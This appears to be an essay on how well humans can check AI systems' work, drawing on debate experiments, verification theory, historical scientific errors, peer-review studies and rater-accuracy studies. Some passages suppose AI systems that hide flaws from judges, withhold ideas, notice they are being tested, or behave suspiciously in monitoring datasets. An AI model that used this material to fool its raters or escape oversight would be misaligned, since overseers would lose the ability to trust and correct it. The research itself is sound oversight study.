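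The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the conjecture in November 2026. Its research system, which ran an Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run. This time a program called Lean checked every step of a formal version, which would have caught a flaw like the one in 2019.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but omits the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the proof becomes trivial and Lean will accept it. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), the project's documentation leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture. This check is needed because AI models wrote the formal statements too. One of the theorems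 also depends on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised.

This is far less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes someone who understands the conjecture. Experts later understood the proof itself. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considered the proof correct without fully understanding it. He mentioned both the Lean check and the researchers who had explained the result. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that once he heard an AI proof in his own field had a Lean version, he was also prepared to presume it was correct before reading it closely.

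### Looking it up

If an AI system cites a web page, a rater can click the link to see whether the page exists. It takes more knowledge to tell whether the page supports the claim and whether its author is trustworthy. Raters are most likely to miss an error when a real source almost supports the claim, or when better sources contradict it but the rater didn't think to search for them.

Rein and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can answer questions outside their field by searching the web. Their test, *GPQA*, has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%.

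The researchers chose questions that are hard to search for, so most factual claims should be easier to check. The non-specialists also had to find an answer rather than check someone's explanation of one. But the result shows that people can have access to information without being able to use it. AI systems have since overtaken the specialists on these questions, so a rater could easily be in the non-specialists' position.

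### Comparing it with something given

An answer key removes most of the difficulty of checking an answer. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a competition maths problem, where anyone with the key can check the final answer. The rater only has to recognise equivalent answers, such as ½ and 0.5. But a rater who relies on the key will repeat any mistakes in it, and can't tell from the final answer alone whether someone reached it by bad reasoning.

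A partial answer key helps less. Wei gives the example "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players will confirm many answers, but if a name isn't on the list, the rater still has to find out whether the person is a lesser-known player or doesn't exist.

Comparison can make a subtle flaw obvious. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) proposes testing raters by introducing a flaw into an AI system's answer and showing them either the original or the altered version. He notes that the task would be easy if raters saw both versions. In ordinary work, they see one answer and have to imagine a better one.

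### Thinking it over

Sometimes the rater has nothing to run, follow, look up or compare, and can only judge whether the work seems right. How well this works depends on what the rater already knows, and the rater will miss any mistake they share with the author.

Leike distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe a crisp task as one with clear criteria, so that people can verify success and experts reliably agree. Proving a theorem is an example. On a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

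Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. Nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues also consider ordinary writing easy to judge. They call a task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so hiring more raters won't solve the problem. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small AI model implies about a much more capable one.

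They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. An AI doing research might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could work out from the name that it was being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a human reviewer might not check the file names.

Showing that a particular task belongs in this category is difficult because it requires knowing the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest sandwiching, or using research questions that people settled after the AI model's training data ended. Both would provide ground truth, but neither quite matches the case they worry about, in which no expert knows the answer.

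*Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) reports that Leike's team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. Leike is still fairly optimistic, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment and could write careful scoring rubrics for others. One reader replied that work that seems crisp contains fuzzy judgements throughout. An AI system that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which results to mention, and it isn't practical to check every such choice.

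### What is missing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth says he can usually verify an AI system's explanation of what a paper has overlooked, but usually can't verify a report that the paper has overlooked nothing. This difficulty affects nearly every way of checking.

In his own example, he searched for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found published figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. He thinks one experiment wasn't measuring what its authors assumed. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, and someone who read just one paper would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

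Joe Carlsmith, another alignment researcher, replied that other fields face much the same problem. Nobody can verify that an AI system has suggested every good way to speed up training, but people can still test the suggestions it makes. He assumed that the system isn't deliberately withholding ideas. His reply works well when a developer wants useful ideas, because a missed idea only slows things down. It is weaker when the developer needs to know that a system has no dangerous flaw, since missing a single flaw can be enough to cause harm.

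A rater can sometimes check every way an answer could be wrong. For example, a rater can confirm that 8,053 is prime by showing that none of the 24 primes below its square root divides it. For most work, though, nobody can list everything that could be wrong.

Planting flaws gives a rough estimate of how many genuine flaws reviewers miss. Suppose a developer hides 20 flaws in a set of reports, and reviewers find 16 of them along with 12 genuine ones. If they find genuine flaws at the same 80% rate, the reports contained 15 genuine flaws and the reviewers missed three. But genuine flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Leike admits that it is difficult to make planted flaws natural, and nobody can plant a kind of flaw they haven't thought of.

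### What a rater cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of a related limit. It starts by partitioning everything a judge might see into groups of items that the judge can't tell apart. If P(s) is what the judge perceives when shown s, then s and t are in the same group when P(s) = P(t). The judge's verdict depends only on what they perceive, so it must be the same for any two items in the same group.

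The reviewer of the training code is in this position. If they can't distinguish harmless random numbers from ones chosen to plant a weakness, they will approve both versions or reject both.

Mahran's main result is that a judge can test whether someone else, such as an AI system, distinguishes at least as much as the judge does, but not how much more. Suppose the judge shows the system an item and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge as that item. A system that confuses two items the judge can distinguish must give the same reply to both, so it will fail on at least one. A system that makes finer distinctions than the judge can pass every time, but it can also behave exactly as if it made no finer distinctions.

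This resembles Wentworth's asymmetry, since in both cases a judge can confirm that something is present but not that it is absent. The reasons differ, because Wentworth's reader might find the missing idea by searching longer, whereas Mahran's judge could test every possible item and still learn nothing about distinctions they can't perceive.

The theory also implies that adding a reviewer lets a group detect more only if the newcomer can distinguish some pair of items that nobody else in the group can. Two security experts with the same training may therefore detect less than one security expert and one statistician. A second similar rater can still help in practice, because real raters get tired and make random errors, which pooling their judgments reduces. The theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes that a judge always reacts to the same thing in the same way.

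A source of information that the AI system can't alter also helps. If a system reports that it ran all the tests, a reviewer can compare the report with the computer's log. Mahran proves that a system controlling one source can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided the reviewer checks the sources against each other.

These results concern what is possible in principle. A system that could in principle fool a judge might not know what the judge notices or be able to work out the right replies. A system can also tell things apart without being competent, since a program that merely copied each item back would pass the test.

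### Impossible to check, or too expensive

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people focus too much on AI actions that nobody could ever understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central case is an AI system taking too many actions for people to examine them all, even though people could eventually understand any one of them.

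Suppose AI agents submit 10,000 code changes a day and a careful review takes two hours. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours, or a day's work for 2,500 people. A company that can spare only 500 hours a day has three minutes per change. It needs to know which errors a reviewer will miss in three minutes, which is hard to predict from the reviewer's accuracy with unlimited time.

The company could instead review a random 250 changes properly. That would give it a fair idea of how common ordinary mistakes are, but if only one change was disastrous, the company would have a 97.5% chance of missing it. For training, Shlegeris suggests that a few expensive judgements may prove better than many cheap ones, if more capable models can learn from fewer examples. More time or money won't help if the reviewer can't perceive the problem at all.

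The company might also look for an easily measured sign that its reviewers are keeping up, such as the share of changes that someone later reverses. If its output of code doubled and that share didn't rise, that would be encouraging. But people reverse a change only when they notice a problem and think it worth undoing, so the share wouldn't show whether the code was gradually becoming harder to maintain.

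STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, already has a similar shortage of time to review proofs. It received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, because AI now makes it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. In November 2026, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions.

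STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry their authors' names. Authors may use AI, but they must submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to give the talk personally and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

A bad talk is much quicker to spot than a bad proof, and making the video also takes authors time. But the talk tests the author's understanding, not the proof's correctness. An author may give a clear talk about a proof with a subtle error, or a confused one about a correct proof that an AI system wrote. STOC has its own reason to test understanding, since it wants speakers who can answer questions. It describes the rules as experiments.

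### Splitting a hard question

When a rater can't judge an entire output, it may help to ask about smaller parts of it. In Leike's example, one AI system has written a large program, and a person probably won't find all its bugs. But if another AI system names a line and an input that makes it fail, the person can check that claim. Leike imagines extending this in levels, with people using assistants they can check to help check more capable ones. He acknowledges that it would be hard to know when to trust an assistant. The person also still depends on the assistant to find the bugs.

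Debate is a way to make sure someone looks for flaws in an answer. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes experiments in which judges answered questions about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge verified quotations. For comparison, other judges heard from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

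Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments.

The judges in these experiments were missing a text, and a quotation could supply the part they needed. Quotations may not help someone who has all the information but doesn't understand it. Michael reports that a Google DeepMind study found no benefit from debate on tasks such as GPQA, where there was no hidden text to quote. That study used AI models as judges, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

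*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps, again with AI models as judges. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was right. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate clearly helped in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

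A critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In those cases, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but if people behave similarly, a rater will benefit when a critic provides an input that breaks the program and the rater tries it.

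### Putting the parts back together

When a question is split into smaller ones, some of those may still be fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming. They think splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Raters can judge each part of an argument correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. In a deductive argument, the conclusion follows if every step is right. But evidence for safety usually consists of many uncertain findings, and how strongly they support a conclusion together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

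Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study would reassure people 80% of the time if the system were safe and 40% of the time if it were dangerous. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 0.1%:

0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.001

Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, each study will be reassuring 80% of the time even if the system is dangerous:

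(0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.09

The chance of danger is now about 9%, roughly ninety times as high. Another hundred studies based on the same theory would barely reduce it. A rater could read all ten studies, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident.

Comparing studies two at a time can miss assumptions they share. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the results are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers may depend on each other in similarly hidden ways. AI could make this worse, because copies of one model may share blind spots and can produce far more papers than people would. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but they can only map the connections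 they know about.

An AI system could instead choose a few key studies, so reviewers would have fewer connections to consider. But they would have to trust that it hadn't left out anything important.

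## What the history of science and medicine shows

Reviewers who combine many studies into one verdict can't wait decades to learn whether they were right, but historians can check how earlier verdicts turned out. This evidence can mislead if the cases are picked to suit a conclusion, since there are enough famous blunders and triumphs to support almost any view of experts.

In each of the four cases below, competent people accepted a claim that evidence or argument later undermined. The cases differ in causal distance and in how exactly people could measure what they were judging. If people judge causally near and measurable matters well, their errors about such matters should be rare and short-lived.

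| What people judged | How near and how measurable | What exposed the error | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether bleeding helps patients with pneumonia | Patients recovered or died within weeks, and anyone could count them | Comparisons of death rates, none of them decisive | Centuries |
| Whether N-rays exist | The effect was immediate, but observers judged faint changes in brightness by eye | A visitor secretly removed part of the apparatus | About 18 months |
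| Whether a proof of the four-colour theorem was valid | Logic fixed the answer, and nothing outside the page mattered | A map on which one step failed | 11 years |
| Whether light needs a medium to travel through | The expected effects were tiny and needed special instruments | An experiment in 1887 and a new theory in 1905 | Most of the 19th century |

### Bloodletting

In the early 19th century, the Paris doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs. Doctors who followed him put leeches on the skin over the organ they suspected. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

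Pierre Louis doubted the theory. He searched his hospital records for patients who had been healthy until they developed the same well-defined form of pneumonia, and found 77. Doctors had first bled 41 of these patients within four days of the illness starting, and the other 36 later. The early group recovered three days sooner on average. But 18 of the 41 patients bled early died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 bled later (25%), according to his count as quoted in *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, a review from the period.

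This evidence was weaker than it may sound. All 77 patients were bled, so Louis could compare early bleeding with late bleeding but not with no bleeding. A patient also had to survive until the fifth day to enter the late group. Louis checked whether one group was more ill than the other and found no difference. He still recommended bleeding for severe cases. His influence is hard to assess, according to the James Lind Library, because Broussais's theories had already lost support.

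*The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (2021) gives death rates for pneumonia patients at several European hospitals when bloodletting was still in use. Of the patients who were bled, 19.9% died, compared with 12.8% of those who were not. Doctors may have bled the sicker patients, so bleeding might not explain the whole gap. Even if it did, a doctor who bled 100 patients would have seen about 80 recover, with no way to see that seven more might have recovered without bleeding.

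Doctors had quick feedback, a countable outcome and plenty of practice, but nothing to compare their results with. The same was true of the programmers in METR's experiment, who knew how long their tasks took but misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

Bloodletting continued long after better numbers became available. *Therapeutic explanation and the Edinburgh bloodletting controversy* describes a dispute among doctors in the 1850s over whether laboratory science or observation of patients should guide treatment. In 1892, William Osler, one of the most respected physicians of his time, still thought a timely bleed could save a pneumonia patient (Hektoen International, 2021). A famous medical textbook considered bloodletting appropriate for pneumonia as late as 1942, almost a century after critics had convincingly challenged it (Thomas, 2014).

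### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. The rays supposedly made a faint spark or glowing screen slightly brighter, and observers in a dark room judged the change by eye. Dozens of other researchers reported seeing the brightening, though many others saw nothing. Blondlot even published the rays' wavelengths.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays out and reading the positions of the brighter spots. Wood quietly took the prism away in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. He described this in *Nature* that September, and most physicists soon lost interest.

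Blondlot's figures were precise, but they came from a cue too faint for anyone to see reliably. More observers wouldn't have helped if they all expected the same thing. Wood's test worked because the observers didn't know that the right answer had changed. A developer could run a similar test on raters who say that a new model's replies are more thoughtful, by swapping the labels on the old and new replies and checking whether the raters still favor the ones labeled as new.

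### Kempe's proof

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe, a barrister and mathematician, published a proof in 1879.

Kempe showed correctly that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then put it back. The last step is difficult only if the country's neighbours use all four colours. In that case, Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours, such as red and green, throughout a connected chain of countries. One swap is enough for a country with four neighbours, but with five he sometimes made two swaps, each of which was fine by itself.

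In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which the first colour swap changes the chain that the second one relies on, so making both swaps leaves two neighbouring countries with the same colour. A reader could approve each swap separately and still miss the error, because it appears only when the two are combined.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, so anyone who trusted Kempe's flawed proof had still reached a true conclusion. The flaw may have gone unnoticed for eleven years as much from lack of attention as from difficulty, since few mathematicians had a reason to check the proof line by line once most considered the problem solved.

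### Did physicists lack evidence for the aether?

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, much as sound travels through air. Bowkis and colleagues use this belief as an example of unreliable judgement in science. They write that physicists widely accepted the aether without supporting evidence, until Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced them to abandon it.

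It seems unfair to fault physicists for believing in the aether. They had strong evidence that light is a wave, and every other wave they knew of travelled through something. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle. Siméon Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. The aether hypothesis had also passed a test. Fresnel had calculated how much moving water should drag light along if the water partly dragged the aether, and in 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured roughly that amount.

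There were also reasons to doubt the aether. It had to be stiff enough to carry light's sideways vibrations, yet planets had to move through it without slowing down. Physicists knew about this problem and spent decades trying to build a model that made sense.

Michelson and Morley expected the pattern of light in their instrument to shift by 0.4 of a band's width as they turned it. The shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that. Belief in the aether survived for a while because George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through it shrink slightly in the direction of motion, which would hide the effect. By 1905 Lorentz's theory and Einstein's made the same predictions for such experiments, so the results could not decide between them. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's largely because it did without a medium that nobody could detect.

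The physicists mostly reasoned well from the evidence they had, and they were still wrong. The aether is therefore good evidence that careful people can share an error, which Bowkis and colleagues need for their argument about hard-to-supervise tasks. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have produced the same answer with more confidence. Training them to avoid biases probably wouldn't have helped much either, because they needed a better instrument and a new idea.

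Bowkis and colleagues add that physics progressed anyway because scientists kept testing their ideas and revising the ones that failed. They think this works less well in psychology, where claims are harder to verify. Like Griffin, they also think alignment research can't depend on it, because some failures are too dangerous to learn from.

### Established treatments on trial

Medicine has something closer to a systematic record of how often experts are wrong than these four stories, because researchers sometimes run a randomised trial of a treatment that doctors already use. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, went through ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the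 rest were inconclusive. Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) later searched more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 such reversals.

The 40% figure may overstate how much of medicine is useless, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody doubts, and journals may prefer surprising results. Still, trained people had used these treatments on their own patients and thought they saw them work.

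One of the best-known reversals involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and doctors could confirm this on a monitor. In a trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Doctors had correctly judged the drugs' immediate effect, which they could measure exactly, but had wrongly assumed that suppressing the extra beats would save lives.

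### Sending the same paper to two committees

Raters who judge AI-written research will be doing something like peer review. The 77% agreement that Leike finds encouraging comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021. It repeated a 2014 test in which Cortes and Lawrence picked about 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

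*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the later results. The committees, which didn't know about the experiment, disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with 25.9% in 2014.

The result looks worse from an author's point of view, because one committee turned down about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the papers they rated highest. When one chose a paper for a talk or special mention, the other did not do so 88.8% of the time. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

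Some of this disagreement is harmless. The rate falls to 16.0% if borderline verdicts count as agreement, and reviewers may reasonably want different things from a paper. But authors know their work better than any reviewer does, and in a survey of that year's authors, those who had written several papers together disagreed on which was better about a third of the time.

Other data support this. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared papers in pairs, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers favoured the same paper 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated two committees of three reviewers and found about as much disagreement as NeurIPS did in 2021.

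All of these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. For the 2014 papers, citation counts about seven years later provide a rough outside standard. Reviewers' scores didn't correlate with citations among the accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Citations partly reflect fashion, but the pattern fits with the committees' disagreement about the best work. Reviewers seem to be better at recognising a poor paper than at telling a good one from an excellent one.

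### Predicting which findings will replicate

A replication repeats a published study with new data, so it provides a firmer test of reviewers' judgments. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers predicted the results of 103 replications in the social and behavioural sciences. The researchers answered surveys and then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. The final price served as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding would replicate.

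The markets correctly predicted the outcome for about 73% of the findings, and the averaged survey answers did so for about 66%. Only 49% of the findings replicated, so predicting failure every time would have been right about half the time. Both sets of forecasts were too optimistic, and the average market price implied a 63% chance of replication.

SCORE, a much larger programme involving 865 researchers, released results in April 2026. Of the 164 papers the researchers tried to replicate, 49% replicated successfully, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked human forecasts against 37 of the programme's replications. Prediction markets were right 73% of the time, and groups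 that discussed each claim in a structured way were right 68% of the time. Such groups were right 84% of the time in an earlier test, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, but that test covered only 25 claims.

Expertise seems to help less than one might expect in predicting which findings will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 well-known findings. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023), a study of forecasts about COVID-19 research, also suggests that judging some findings may not require expertise. This could be because most scientists rarely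 get feedback on whether the findings they believe can be replicated.

A simple formula can predict whether a finding will replicate about as well as experts trading in a prediction market, even though the experts know the field and can read the papers. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) predicted replications of 70 findings from the original studies' test statistics alone and compared their forecasts with market prices. They used the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The formula scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. This overall difference means little, because the formula did better in economics, the same in psychology and worse in social science.

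Programs that use more elaborate methods have been less reliable. None of SCORE's three automated systems performed consistently well. In a public contest that followed, no team beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

Replication is also an imperfect ground truth. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 definitions of success to SCORE's replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The usual definition requires a statistically significant result in the original direction, which a small study can easily miss even when the effect is real. Vu and Faridani estimate that when a finding in experimental economics only just reaches the usual 5% significance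 threshold, there is a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises that chance to only 21%. A scientist who believed the finding and bet that it would replicate could therefore lose the bet even if the effect is real.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Whole fields seem to have a much better record than individual verdicts. This matters for an argument Carlsmith made in a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

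Evaluation is easiest where researchers are trying to raise a score, such as how well an AI model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He considers the human record there fairly strong, because fields like physics and biology have clearly progressed and their experts agree about a lot. He credits experiments, which test theories against the world, and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Progress is slower where scientists lack these. For example, neuroscientists are limited in what they can do to a living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

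In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debates. He thinks the record here is weak because people disagree widely and for a long time, though philosophers often agree about which work is good.

He classes much alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. Researchers can look inside an AI model, and they can rerun an experiment much faster than a biologist can. But he worries most about overall strategies, descriptions of possible threats, and many arguments for a system's safety, which he counts as conceptual research.

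Wentworth objected that normal science depends on conceptual work, such as finding the wrong assumption he thinks lies behind one of the two conflicting brain measurements in his example. He expects that some of the alignment experiments Carlsmith admires have similar flaws. Carlsmith replied that he categorizes claims by how people can check them, not by the kind of thinking needed to come up with them. Relativity took a huge conceptual leap, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could evaluate it through mathematics and predictions.

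Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought the three categories distracted from a simpler scale of how easy a claim is to verify. He also gave a social explanation for the record. In a field like biology, people who work out the answer early from hints can gather more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to give in. Philosophers have no such way to end an argument, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what matters in the end, but thought it important to say what makes a claim easy to verify.

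The historical evidence supports the general ordering but suggests that Carlsmith overestimates how reliably people can judge the easier categories. The heart drugs improved a measurement, but more patients died. Forecasters predicting whether results in ordinary experimental science would replicate were right only about 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Physics and medicine did well over the long run because people kept testing claims after the first reviewers had accepted them, but a rater judging a new experiment doesn't have the results of later tests.

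For conceptual research, the historical record is harder to interpret than either side suggests. When disagreement lasts, many people must be wrong, but some may still be able to recognise a good argument.

### The errors nobody has found

Historians can only write about mistakes that somebody noticed, and this distorts the record. Suppose experts make 100 mistakes that are easy to test and 100 that are hard. Each year, someone exposes 10% of the remaining easy ones and 1% of the remaining hard ones. After 20 years, about 88 of the easy mistakes and 18 of the hard ones have been exposed.

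A historian with that list would conclude that experts mostly make mistakes about things that are easy to test, even though they made just as many about things that are hard to test. Every error on the list would have lasted less than 20 years, while 82 of the hard-to-test errors would still be in the textbooks. So the eleven years that Kempe's error survived can't serve as an estimate of how long a subtle error usually lasts.

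The historical examples also make experts look less reliable than they were, because people retell the errors and not the thousands of correct proofs from 1879. The NeurIPS experiments are less affected by this bias, since the organisers chose papers at random. The surveys of medical practice fall between the two, because they leave out treatments that nobody thought to test.

The people who found these errors also had a lot of help. Louis had years of hospital records, and Heawood had a published proof that he was free to challenge. Wood could visit a rival's laboratory and publish what he saw in a journal read by physicists everywhere. It took a randomised trial with about 1,500 patients to show that the heart drugs were killing people. A rater with an hour and a scoring form has none of this, so the successes of science are weak evidence of what that rater can do alone.

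A developer could gather some of this evidence by keeping the outputs its raters approve, picking some at random a year later, and paying different people to look for mistakes, with a bonus for each one they find. By then, some of the code will have failed in use, and other researchers may have tried to repeat some of the experiments. Random selection would help avoid the problem historians face, because the sample wouldn't consist only of outputs that had already caused trouble.

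## How accurate raters are when tested on AI-oversight tasks

Researchers can measure how well a rater does with an hour and a scoring form by asking questions whose answers they already know. Three linked studies did this with paid workers from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had them check single sentences from a chatbot's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used nine sets of questions, on topics ranging from suspicious AI behaviour to graduate-level science. The largest study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used eight sets related to AI safety.

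"Complementarity" here means that people and AI judge better together than either does alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes. To look for it, the researchers first had to measure the accuracy of people and AI separately.

### Checking a chatbot's sentences

Jain and colleagues used sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would say that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. The 475 raters had passed general competence checks but were not selected for skill at checking facts. After a short tutorial and a quiz, they researched each sentence online and classified it. The researchers then reduced every verdict to "accurate" or "inaccurate" and counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake.

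A single rater was right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority of five such raters would have been right about 90% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives the majority's accuracy as 84.7% instead, but that is still well short of 90%, so the raters must have shared many of their errors.

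The researchers' AI fact-checker, built from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 87.7% of the time. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, but the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

The published figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the raters' majority judgment about 82%. The sentences that were harder for the AI were also harder for people, but people's accuracy was 11 points lower on them and the AI's was 32 points lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and people might have a smaller advantage over a current one, or none.

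### Suspicious assistants and hard questions

Xu and colleagues recruited 420 people from a pool of Prolific workers experienced in evaluating AI. The participants could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI, so the results may overstate how well people judge unaided. The table gives accuracy on the questions set aside for testing.

| Dataset | What people had to do | One person | Majority | GPT-5-mini |
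|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Decide whether an AI tutor is behaving suspiciously | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer a short factual question | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Web of Lies | Decide whether an AI assistant discussing a factual question is behaving suspiciously | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| FACTS Search | Answer a factual question by searching | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
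| QuALITY | Answer a question about a long text | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer a graduate-level science question | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| SHADE-Arena | Decide whether an AI agent doing office work is behaving suspiciously | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve a reasoning puzzle | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer an expert-level academic question | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |

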